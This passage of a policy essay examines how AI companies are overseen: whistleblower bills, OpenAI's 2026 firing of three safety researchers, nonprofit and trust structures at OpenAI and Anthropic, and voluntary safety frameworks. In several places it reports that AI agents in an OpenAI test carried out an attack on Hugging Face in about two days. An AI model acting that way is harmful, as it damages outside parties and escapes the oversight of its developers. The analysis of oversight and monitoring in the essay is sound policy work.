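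The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would widen federal protection. It would cover people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the company has broken no law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the federal government has used this standard for its own employees for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe before someone may speak. They add that an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face attack and warned the government might have had no clear protection, because no law specifically prohibited the risk.

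The bill would also restrict agreements that force employees into private arbitration, where disputes stay out of public view. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors and give them six years to file a claim, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It would not pay rewards to whistleblowers.

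Congress has not passed the bill. Grassley tried to get it through the Senate by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November. He and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. This year even the defence bill's future is uncertain, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). On December 1, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described continuing negotiations over what to attach to it. The draft of a third proposal, the Great American AI Act, also contained whistleblower protections. According to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, its sponsors split the draft into 11 bills, none of which had reached the House floor by mid-September. Any bill that doesn't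 pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced.

Trade secrecy can keep an employee quiet even where retaliation is illegal. Sonia Katyal, in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that whistleblower protection could make companies' proprietary algorithms less opaque. She describes Christopher Wylie, who exposed the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data, as one of the few technology whistleblowers who had risked liability for breaking a confidentiality agreement. A 2016 US law lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. It offers much less help to an engineer who wants to report a gap in monitoring that is dangerous but legal.

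### Who exposes fraud, and what it costs them

Employees have a good record of exposing misconduct in other industries. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, more than the auditors (10%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%), whose jobs include looking for fraud. Journalists exposed 13%, as did regulators outside the financial markets.

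Of the employees who exposed fraud and whose names became public, 82% said they were fired, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly changed. Money seems to be part of the reason some employees speak out anyway. Under the False Claims Act, someone who exposes a fraud against the US government can receive a share of the money it recovers. This matters especially in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of health-care frauds, compared with 14% in other industries, and the researchers found no evidence that the rewards led to more frivolous suits.

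These figures cover only frauds that somebody discovered, and weak monitoring is usually not fraud. Health care may also differ from the rest of the economy in other ways. But the comparison suggests that protection from retaliation might not be enough, because even an employee who wins a lawsuit can spend years in court.

A reward tied to today's AI penalties would be small. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in larger cases. The same percentages of SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million would be $100,000 to $300,000. That may not tempt a researcher who holds millions of dollars in company stock.

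### The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and a third safety researcher, Jasmine Wang. The case shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell retaliation from ordinary discipline.

The three say they had spent months urging OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning visible and to cooperate more with outsiders on safety. In August, Balesni and some colleagues proposed that AI companies agree not to pursue designs that hide a model's chain of thought from people. Balesni says he discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He also sent a version to an outside safety researcher, and says OpenAI had authorised the contact and that he had removed company secrets. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which came out of a test. METR had hired the same researcher to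 help read the logs, and Korbak exchanged messages with him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On September 1, The Information reported that Astra, a new OpenAI model close to public release, used a technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused". The company started looking for the source of the leak. According to Hindustan Times, security staff called the three researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones and saw that some had set their Signal messages with the outside researcher to disappear. A week later, OpenAI dismissed the three in simultaneous meetings.

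OpenAI says the three researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces an October 9 statement in which the company said its investigation had found more than the researchers described in a public letter the day before. OpenAI also denied that it had dismissed them, or had ever dismissed anyone, for raising safety concerns. A spokeswoman said the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. OpenAI has also referred to a "pattern of misconduct" without publishing details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

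Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that it had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when. He received nothing in writing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his post: "talking to METR was my job". Balesni says the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He understood this as an accusation that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026).

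Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what OpenAI thinks she did wrong. All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders, and the outside researcher denies being the source for The Information.

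OpenAI has some points in its favour. The design of a frontier model is a valuable secret, and even Anthropic keeps its models' architecture from the METR employees in its offices. Disappearing messages also prevent a company from checking whether an employee leaked anything, although Korbak says they are a common security practice in Silicon Valley. OpenAI had also tolerated a good deal of public criticism. On September 11, Korbak posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and glad that he could say so, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*.

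But a company that tolerates an employee's opinions may still object when he gives facts to an assessor. OpenAI could have told each researcher privately what information they had mishandled, but the researchers say it did not. Without those details, outsiders can't tell which account is right. Both could be partly true if the researchers broke OpenAI's rules while trying to help assessors whose access they considered too limited. Balesni half hoped that it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

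SB 53 might protect some of what the researchers did. Their internal warnings could qualify if they reasonably believed that less readable models created a catastrophic risk. Their messages to METR probably would not, because the law does not cover disclosures to outside assessors. An employee who tells the attorney general about a gap in monitoring is therefore better protected than one who tells an assessor the company invited to look for gaps.

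The dismissals may discourage other employees whatever OpenAI's motive was. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders (CNBC, 2026). He is not a neutral source, but the worry is plausible, because people who don't know exactly which rule their colleagues broke will tend to avoid anything similar. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may talk to auditors. OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo set some, though mainly by limiting which employees could talk freely.

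Two earlier disputes at OpenAI were also hard for outsiders to judge. In April 2024 the company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, as Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported. Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a planned product for public use. The company accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. These cases help explain why employees might suspect a pattern of retaliation, though they don't prove one.

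### Resignations and open letters

An employee who resigns in public no longer has to fear dismissal. Jacob Coxon resigned publicly from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that the leading developers were "gaming with our lives". Later that month, David Robinson left OpenAI's Safety Systems team and criticised the company's "unimpeded optimism" in *The Atlantic*, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). Resignations attract attention because the speaker gives something up. But employees who leave also lose access to the logs and can no longer object from inside the company. The economist Albert Hirschman noted in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave.

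An open letter lets employees speak out without resigning and spreads the risk among those who sign. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They said that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because those laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated.

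In the summer of 2026, Wang and other employees of major developers signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which called for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up. Amodei and Altman both endorsed the idea of pacing in September. The letter may have helped by giving them a proposal that some of their own staff already supported. But METR published its report on the Hugging Face attack in late August, and Coxon, who said the report had shaken him, resigned days later. The executives endorsed pacing only after both events, so it's hard to tell how much the letter contributed.

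The letter put fairly weak pressure on any one employer. No single developer could arrange an international slowdown, so an executive could agree with the signatories without changing much at work. The letter also concerned the speed of development more than monitoring. A letter asking OpenAI to publish how many alerts its reviewers dismiss would be more uncomfortable for the company, because OpenAI could do that on its own.

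In 2018, several thousand Google employees signed a letter asking the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. It dropped that commitment in 2025, and the employees had no way to hold the company to it.

### Shares, salaries and scarce skills

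AI developers pay many employees partly in shares, which can make speaking out very expensive. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. According to Sayidali and colleagues, his refusal put at risk nearly $2 million in vested shares, which he had already earned. After press coverage, OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it. According to Portfolio's *Visszavonta vitatott kilépési záradékát az OpenAI* (2024), the company said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would.

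Even without such a clause, an employee who leaves usually gives up her unvested shares, and a scandal over monitoring could reduce the value of the shares she keeps. In the bridge example, a 5% chance of losing a $3 million licence outweighed $100,000 in lost pay. To outweigh $2 million at the same odds, the licence would have to be worth more than $40 million. Even if AI engineers had a professional body, it would therefore have trouble competing with the pay at a successful AI company.

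Wealth can also make employees braver. Someone who has sold a few million dollars of shares can afford to resign, hire a lawyer and wait for another job. A reviewer on an ordinary salary probably can't, although she may be the one who knows which threats the company missed.

Researchers' scarce skills also give them some protection. A developer known for punishing safety staff may struggle to hire them, and outside groups compete for the same people. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, CNBC reported, though it still has fewer than 50 full-time staff. But the field is small, and if one developer accuses a researcher of leaking, others may be wary of her too.

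Employees with this much bargaining power don't always use it to restrain the company. When OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought him back. He returned within five days. Many of the employees had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and his dismissal had put the sale in doubt.

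## Missions written into company charters

When OpenAI's staff forced its nonprofit directors to back down in November 2023, the directors had no shareholders to satisfy and a legal duty to a charitable mission. OpenAI has since restructured, and Anthropic has a different structure. Both structures give power over the company to people who are not supposed to profit from it personally, an idea that long predates AI.

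### Why a ban on taking profits might help

A donor who pays to send food to a famine abroad can't see whether it arrives. If the supplier is a for-profit company, its owners can send half the food and keep the rest of the money. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980) that this problem, which he called contract failure, explains why nonprofits exist. Under the non-distribution constraint, a nonprofit's managers can't pay the savings out to themselves, so they have less reason to cheat. *Assessing the "Contract Failure" Explanation for Nonprofit Organizations and Their Tax-Exempt Status* gives nursing care as another example of a service whose quality buyers struggle to observe.

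The same reasoning predicts better monitoring at a nonprofit AI developer. If an executive at a for-profit company saved $10 million a year by halving the team that reviews flagged conversations, she would raise profits and probably the value of her own shares. At a nonprofit, she would have to spend the savings on the organisation's work.

This assumes that she can't take the money in another form, such as a much larger salary, and that she doesn't want anything else it could buy. A nonprofit that hopes to build the world's most capable AI can always use another $10 million for computers. Hansmann also had in mind buyers who choose a nonprofit because they trust it. But most of the people hurt by weak monitoring aren't buyers, so a nonprofit developer might gain few customers by being careful.

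### Staff who share the mission

A mission may also change how hard people work. *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) models organisations whose staff care about the result as well as their pay.

In a simplified version of their model, a reviewer chooses an effort level e, which is also the probability that she catches a threat. The effort costs her e²/2. Catching the threat is worth π to her employer and θ to her personally, because she cares about the victims, and the employer pays her a bonus b if she succeeds. She therefore chooses e = b + θ. The employer wants to maximise (π − b)(b + θ), so it offers:

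b = (π − θ)/2, as long as θ is less than π

If π is 0.6 and the reviewer doesn't care about the victims (θ = 0), the bonus is 0.3 and she catches 30% of threats. If θ is 0.4, the employer can cut the bonus to 0.1 and she catches 50%. Her motivation matters even more when the employer can't tell whether she caught anything and so can't pay a bonus. The indifferent reviewer then makes no effort, while the motivated one still catches 40%.

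In the model, a developer with a sincere mission can get decent monitoring without measuring it. But people may join an AI company because they want to build powerful AI, and have little interest in policing it. Besley and Ghatak also warn that matching staff to a mission can entrench resistance to change. A team that joined to prevent bioweapons might be slow to take threats against a school seriously. Motivated staff also need some authority. The two employees in the Tumbler Ridge case, which concerned the public use of ChatGPT, allegedly lacked it.

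### Private equity in nursing homes

Nobody has tested these theories on AI developers, but researchers have studied ownership in nursing homes, where quality is also hard to see. The most informative study, *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (2024) by Atul Gupta, Sabrina Howell, Constantine Yannelis and Abhinav Gupta, examined US homes that private-equity firms had bought. These firms typically borrow heavily to buy a company and aim to sell it at a profit within several years, which gives managers a strong reason to cut costs.

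Nursing homes admitted healthier patients after private-equity firms bought them, so a simple comparison of death rates would have been misleading. Gupta and colleagues instead used how far patients lived from private-equity homes to estimate how this ownership affected patients on short stays paid for by Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. Patients tend to choose a home near where they live, so someone who lives close to a private-equity home is more likely to go there for reasons unrelated to her health.

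The researchers found that going to a nursing home owned by private equity raised the death rate during the stay and the following 90 days by about 11%. Nurse staffing, compliance with care standards and several measures of patients' well-being also declined. The estimate applies to patients whose choice of home depended on distance, and the researchers described the overall effects as nuanced, with bad outcomes for a subset of patients.

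Most American nursing homes were already for-profit, so the study shows what happens when the pressure for profit increases, but doesn't directly compare nonprofits with companies. *Quality of care in for-profit and not-for-profit nursing homes* (Comondore et al., 2009) reviewed 82 studies that do. In 40 of them, all the statistically significant differences favoured the nonprofits, while in three they all favoured the for-profit homes. The rest had less consistent results. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the distance method, because patients in the two kinds of home may differ.

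The parallel with monitoring is fairly good in some respects, since in both cases managers save money immediately by employing fewer people, and the people harmed can rarely prove the cause. But nursing wages are a large share of a home's costs, while reviewers' wages are probably a tiny share of an AI developer's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. A developer has less to gain from dismissing reviewers than from declining to pause a valuable training run. Developers also don't usually carry debt from a private-equity purchase. The study is good evidence that owners' incentives can affect quality that outsiders can't see, but its 11% figure can't be used to estimate the size of the effect in AI.

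### Neglect without profit

Critics of Hansmann reply that people also neglect their duties when they have no profit motive. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) concludes that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy than companies. It also objects to the usual method, which compares how much nonprofit and company managers would personally gain from cheating. One reason to doubt this comparison is that a nonprofit manager who gains little from neglect may also lose little, since she has no shareholders to demand an explanation.

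Public bodies have similar failures. In 2014 the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs found that about 1,700 veterans waiting for a first appointment at a public hospital system in Phoenix, Arizona, were not on the official waiting list. In a sample of patients, the average wait was 115 days, while the hospital system had reported 24. Nobody could take a profit, but the department considered waiting times when deciding managers' awards and pay rises. Managers at a nonprofit AI developer could similarly underreport missed threats if they were judged on growth.

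A second reply is that profit pays for monitoring. OpenAI has said it received only about $130 million in donations as a nonprofit. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion of it, according to Mowshowitz. Reading millions of agent transcripts takes computing power and skilled people, and a charity might not be able to afford either. This seems right, but money only makes good monitoring affordable, and the investors who supply it usually expect the company to grow, which means more conversations and agents to monitor.

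### What Delaware requires of a public benefit corporation

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public purpose in the charter. The people materially affected include victims of a threat the company missed.

But under Delaware's statute, directors' duty to balance interests is not a duty to the people affected, and only shareholders can sue to enforce it. Victims can still sue over their injuries, as the families in Tumbler Ridge have done, but they cannot sue on the ground that the board gave their interests too little weight. This restriction is defensible, because if everyone affected could sue, a ChatGPT user might claim that the board had neglected her privacy while a stranger claimed that it should have reported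 her to the police.

Anthropic's stock exchange listing has made it much easier for shareholders to sue over the company's mission. Shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed, $2 million of its shares, whichever is less. Reuters reported that Anthropic expected a valuation of $1.5 trillion when it listed, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). At that value, 2% is $30 billion. Anthropic listed in November, and its shares closed at $88.91 on November 20 (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026). At that price, a shareholder needs about 22,500 shares to meet the $2 million threshold, and some employees probably own that many.

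Winning would still be difficult. A director meets the duty if she is informed, has no conflict of interest and makes a decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgement could approve. A board that read a careful briefing and then spent very little on monitoring would probably meet the duty.

At least every two years, the company must also send shareholders a statement about how it has promoted its public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. The board chooses the standards for judging this. Unless the charter requires it, the company doesn't have to publish the statement or let an outsider check it. A developer could therefore satisfy the law without disclosing anything about how often its monitoring misses problems.

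### The OpenAI Foundation's powers

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and four years later created a for-profit arm that capped investors' profits. In October 2025 it removed the cap and turned the business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who protect charitable assets, agreed not to object in return for commitments from OpenAI.

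The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company through special Class N shares. Only the Foundation's board can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them, according to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The Foundation has no shareholders, and its directors choose their own successors.

On safety and security issues, OpenAI's corporate charter replaces Delaware's balancing duty with a requirement that directors consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests. On paper, this comes close to giving full weight to harm to outsiders in the earlier monitoring model. However, Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and advocates who criticised the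 restructuring, pointed out that OpenAI has not published how it decides which issues count as safety and security. For example, directors could treat hiring 50 more people to review ChatGPT conversations as a safety decision or as an ordinary budget decision in which profit matters.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has an approval right over OpenAI's actions on safety. It can order safeguards, up to halting a model's release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The agreement has less detail on models that are already running. The committee's general authority covers both development and deployment, so it could probably order changes to a test, to internal use or to a public product, but halting a release is the only stoppage expressly included in the agreement. The contract that sets out the approval right is not public.

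The committee's chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. He may attend all of the company's board and committee meetings and must be given any safety information that the company's board receives. So he is automatically entitled only to information that managers give the board, and they might not report an alert they consider minor.

The Foundation could get more than this, because the agreement obliges the company to supply, free of charge, the staff, models and other resources that the Foundation reasonably needs. If they disagree, the Foundation's board makes the final decision. The Foundation could presumably ask for engineers to read monitoring logs for the committee. But in September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had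 hired people to give away money. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization."

At that time, everyone on the Foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. People who sit on both boards supervise decisions they made as company directors. According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the Foundation had to have, within a year, at least two directors who were not on the company's board. A month before the deadline, OpenAI had not named the second. The two directors it added in July joined both boards, and both run companies that are OpenAI customers.

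The company needs the Foundation's written approval to weaken the structure, and the Foundation must give California at least 21 days' notice before approving the most important changes. The attorney general can take a dispute over the agreement to a court in San Francisco, though he has no express veto. He can therefore enforce parts of the mission for the public, which victims can't do under Delaware law. His November lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack names the Foundation as a defendant but relies on other laws. The arrangement also depends a lot on who the Foundation's directors are, because they can choose to give up the Class N shares.

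### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic, which has no nonprofit parent, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose special share lets it elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. They are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, and their share carries no right to profits, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public. Anthropic has in effect applied Hansmann's argument to the trustees, while the company can still pay profits to its other shareholders.

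Another special share gives Anthropic's seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. The co-founders hold this share through a jointly owned company. If a majority of the co-founders still involved can't agree, its votes generally follow those of ordinary voting shareholders (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

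The trust has not always used its power to choose a majority of the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, described a board of seven seats, four of which the trust was entitled to fill. The trust had left one of its seats empty for at least four months, since a director resigned in May. It thereby gave up its majority, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could usually break a tie.

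Anthropic's public descriptions of the trust don't mention a right to see monitoring results. A notice from Anthropic about a new trustee described the trust's role as choosing directors and advising the board and management. Earlier versions of the company's safety framework promised to share certain risk reports with the trustees, but the company still selects the facts in such reports. Directors can ask managers for more information. The board's safety and risk committee has two members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, and loops lists both among the directors chosen by the trust.

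The trustees can't halt a deployment, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that they can't directly dismiss Amodei either. If they thought a model in public use was dangerous, they would have to persuade the directors to act, or replace enough of them with people who would. This could work in a dispute lasting months, but it would have been far too slow for the attack on Hugging Face, which agents in an OpenAI test carried out in about two days. No board would respond that quickly, so directors and trustees have to do most of their work beforehand, by deciding who may stop a run and how many people watch the alerts.

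How easily the trust can be changed is harder to assess. Under its original terms from 2023, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could alter its powers without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz concluded from the 2026 filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust offers strong protection against outside investors but little against the insiders whose monitoring it should be checking. He also thought it looked like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety.

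| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the company's directors | The Foundation's board | The trust chooses a majority; the founders' votes normally decide the rest |
| Who chooses the overseers | The Foundation's directors elect their successors | The trustees elect their successors |
| Who sees monitoring results | Managers and the company's board; Kolter receives safety information that goes to the board | Managers and the company's board; the trustees have no published right to see the logs |
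| Who can halt a deployment | Managers, the company's board, and the safety committee at least before release | Managers and the company's board |
| How the terms can change | With the Foundation's approval, after notice to the attorneys general for major changes | By shareholder vote, with or without the trustees' consent depending on the change |
| Who can enforce the mission from outside | The attorneys general, and shareholders with a large enough stake | Shareholders with a large enough stake |

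### November 2023

OpenAI's board crisis tested the power to remove a chief executive, which both structures still depend on. The directors had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, and no court ruled otherwise. They lost because the company would have been worth little without its employees. In Besley and Ghatak's terms, the staff seem to have shared Altman's version of the mission more than the board's, although the planned share sale gave many of them another reason to back him. Three of the four directors who voted to dismiss him lost their seats.

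The board also seems to have known too little. Helen Toner, one of the three, said in 2024 that Altman had several times given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that they had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. OpenAI disputes that safety was the issue. According to its summary, a law firm that reviewed the dismissal for the new board found that it resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or security. The firm's full report is not public.

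If Toner is right, the directors had the strongest sanction available but lacked the facts to use it early or explain it convincingly. If they could have shown employees a record of ignored alerts, they might have kept some of them on their side. Anthropic's trustees could face a similar revolt, and employees there also have formal votes on limited matters.

### The restructuring and Musk's lawsuit

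After the crisis, OpenAI wanted a structure more acceptable to investors. Reuters reported in September 2024 that OpenAI planned to move control of the business away from the nonprofit. California's attorney general asked questions that December, and his office wrote in a letter that OpenAI's founding documents had "irrevocably dedicated" its assets to charity, according to KPBS's *California is investigating OpenAI’s conversion to a for-profit company* (2025). The nonprofit kept control in the final version of the restructuring.

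OpenAI's restructuring is probably the best evidence that a charitable mission can have legal force, because an ordinary company could have reorganised itself without asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the result contrary to OpenAI's mission but a substantial improvement on the original proposal. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported unanswered questions about how the Foundation would stay independent of the company it controlled.

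Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who owns a competing AI company, had sued in 2024 to stop the conversion. The case went to trial in the spring of 2026 but did not undo the restructuring, which was still in place that September. In sworn testimony for the case, Kolter said that the safety committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model, and that its requests for more data had delayed others. He had met no resistance, according to the transcript quoted in Not For Private Gain.

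So the committee does use its power over releases, at least sometimes. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which models it delayed or why, and it's hard to tell whether managers didn't resist because they respect the committee or because it asked for little. The Hugging Face attack is less encouraging, because the agents responsible were still being tested and the committee had no pending release to block. The public doesn't know whether anyone told the committee beforehand about the warning signs staff had seen. OpenAI gave the committee oversight of the investigation afterwards.

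### New investors and share offerings

The Foundation received about 26% of OpenAI in the restructuring, a stake then worth $130 billion. Not For Private Gain valued it at close to $200 billion in September 2026. The Foundation can spend this money only on its purpose, but it still gains when the company grows. If the safety committee halted an important release and OpenAI's value fell by 5%, the Foundation would lose about $10 billion, ten times the minimum it had planned to spend over the coming year on causes such as curing diseases. A director with no personal financial stake could sincerely hesitate to halt a release for that reason.

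Investors without votes can still put pressure on a company through their business with it. Microsoft kept rights to some of OpenAI's research in the restructuring, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI needs a great deal of revenue to meet that commitment, and a long safety pause would make it harder to earn. In Anthropic's November offering, Google bought about $10 billion of shares, and Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers to help finance its payments, bought about $1 billion. The shares Anthropic created for strategic partners like these generally carry no votes, but a company can't easily ignore a supplier it owes money.

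Anthropic has warned investors that its mission may lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities, which should make it harder for them to complain if it later withdraws a product. The founders' 50.1% of the votes also protects the company from a shareholder campaign to cut spending on monitoring, but it would defeat a campaign to increase that spending too. Nasdaq's rules exempt Anthropic from some requirements for independent directors because the trust controls the board. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who co-founded the company with her brother Dario and others, sits on the committee that handles board nominations.

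OpenAI also expects to go public. Altman called a listing "the most likely path" on the day the restructuring closed, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that the Foundation's Class N rights and the safety committee's contract would remain in force after a listing. If an offering required OpenAI to reduce the Class N rights, the attorney general would have 21 days to review the change before the Foundation could consent to it.

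## Voluntary pledges and pressure from other firms

OpenAI needs its Foundation's written approval to weaken its corporate structure, but it can weaken a safety policy by publishing a new version. AI developers can weaken most of their pledges about monitoring in the same way. A company can usually withdraw a promise it made voluntarily, so the promise is binding only if breaking or withdrawing it would have serious consequences for the company.

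### What it costs to break a pledge

The most obvious cost of abandoning a pledge is bad publicity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has promised to have staff review every serious flag within a day, and that keeping the promise costs $50 million a year. Withdrawing it publicly would cost $80 million in bad press and failed hires. Breaking it quietly would cost $200 million if outsiders found out, but with a 10% chance of discovery, the expected cost is only $20 million. The threat of bad publicity would then discourage the developer from withdrawing the promise, but its cheapest option would be to leave the promise on its website and not pay for the reviews.

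Keeping the promise is a company's cheapest option once the chance of being caught breaking it exceeds 25%. Researchers who score companies on their promises could raise that chance if they can see the monitoring work. Other developers might be better at catching broken promises, because they know what good monitoring takes and often hire one another's former staff.

The law can penalize developers caught breaking their safety promises. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own safety framework and, if it materially changes the framework, to publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days. The developer can therefore change its promises, but it can be penalized for ignoring them while they are in force. California's lawsuit against OpenAI also treats safety promises as potentially deceptive statements. These legal risks give lawyers a reason to make future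 promises vaguer.

### What the safety frameworks promise about monitoring

| | OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) | Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4 (July 2026) | Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After release | Lists monitoring of users among the safeguards it may rely on | Explains the risks of its models, and its safeguards, in periodic Risk Reports | Updates its safety case for a model when new evidence calls for it |
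| Internal use | Covers harm from a misaligned model inside the company | Risk Reports also cover some internal use | Reviews large-scale internal use of models that reach its threshold for AI research |
| Who verifies | An internal advisory group, the company's leadership and a board committee | Anthropic, with outside reviewers in some cases | Google's own governance bodies |
| How it changes | OpenAI revises it and calls it a "living document" | Anthropic publishes each version with a log of changes | Google revises it periodically |

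OpenAI promised in its *Preparedness Framework* to confirm internally and show externally that its safeguards are sufficient. But none of the three developers commits to a miss rate, a number of reviewers or a deadline for investigating flags on a public product. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong post, welcomed the attention to misaligned models in internal use. But it objected that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI did not specify how certain it had to be that a safeguard worked.

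In the 2025 revision, OpenAI also removed from the framework the risk that its models could manipulate people on a large scale. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would instead rely on its terms of service and on monitoring released models for violations. Monitoring thus became a main defence against that risk, which was no longer subject to the framework's testing and review.

All three frameworks leave room for a developer to do less if its rivals do. OpenAI said it might release a model with "critical risk" if a competitor already had, according to Fortune. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* added conditions, including that OpenAI would publicly acknowledge any such change. Google DeepMind warns in its framework that its adoption of the measures may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. Each clause is reasonable on its own, but together they mean that a single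 careless developer could release the others from their promises.

In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show regulators how its practices fit California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. The Preparedness Framework remains its main policy and includes practices that the company says go beyond current legal requirements. If a court treated only the newer document as the framework that SB 53 requires, OpenAI could more easily break the extra promises in the older one.

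The Preparedness Framework seems to have influenced OpenAI at least once. In August 2026 the company said a model still in development, Astra, might have reached the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened safeguards and prepared another version of the framework. OpenAI restarted the run on August 28. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also gave the Hugging Face attack as a reason for the company's changes, so it's unclear whether the threshold alone would have led to the pause.

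### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

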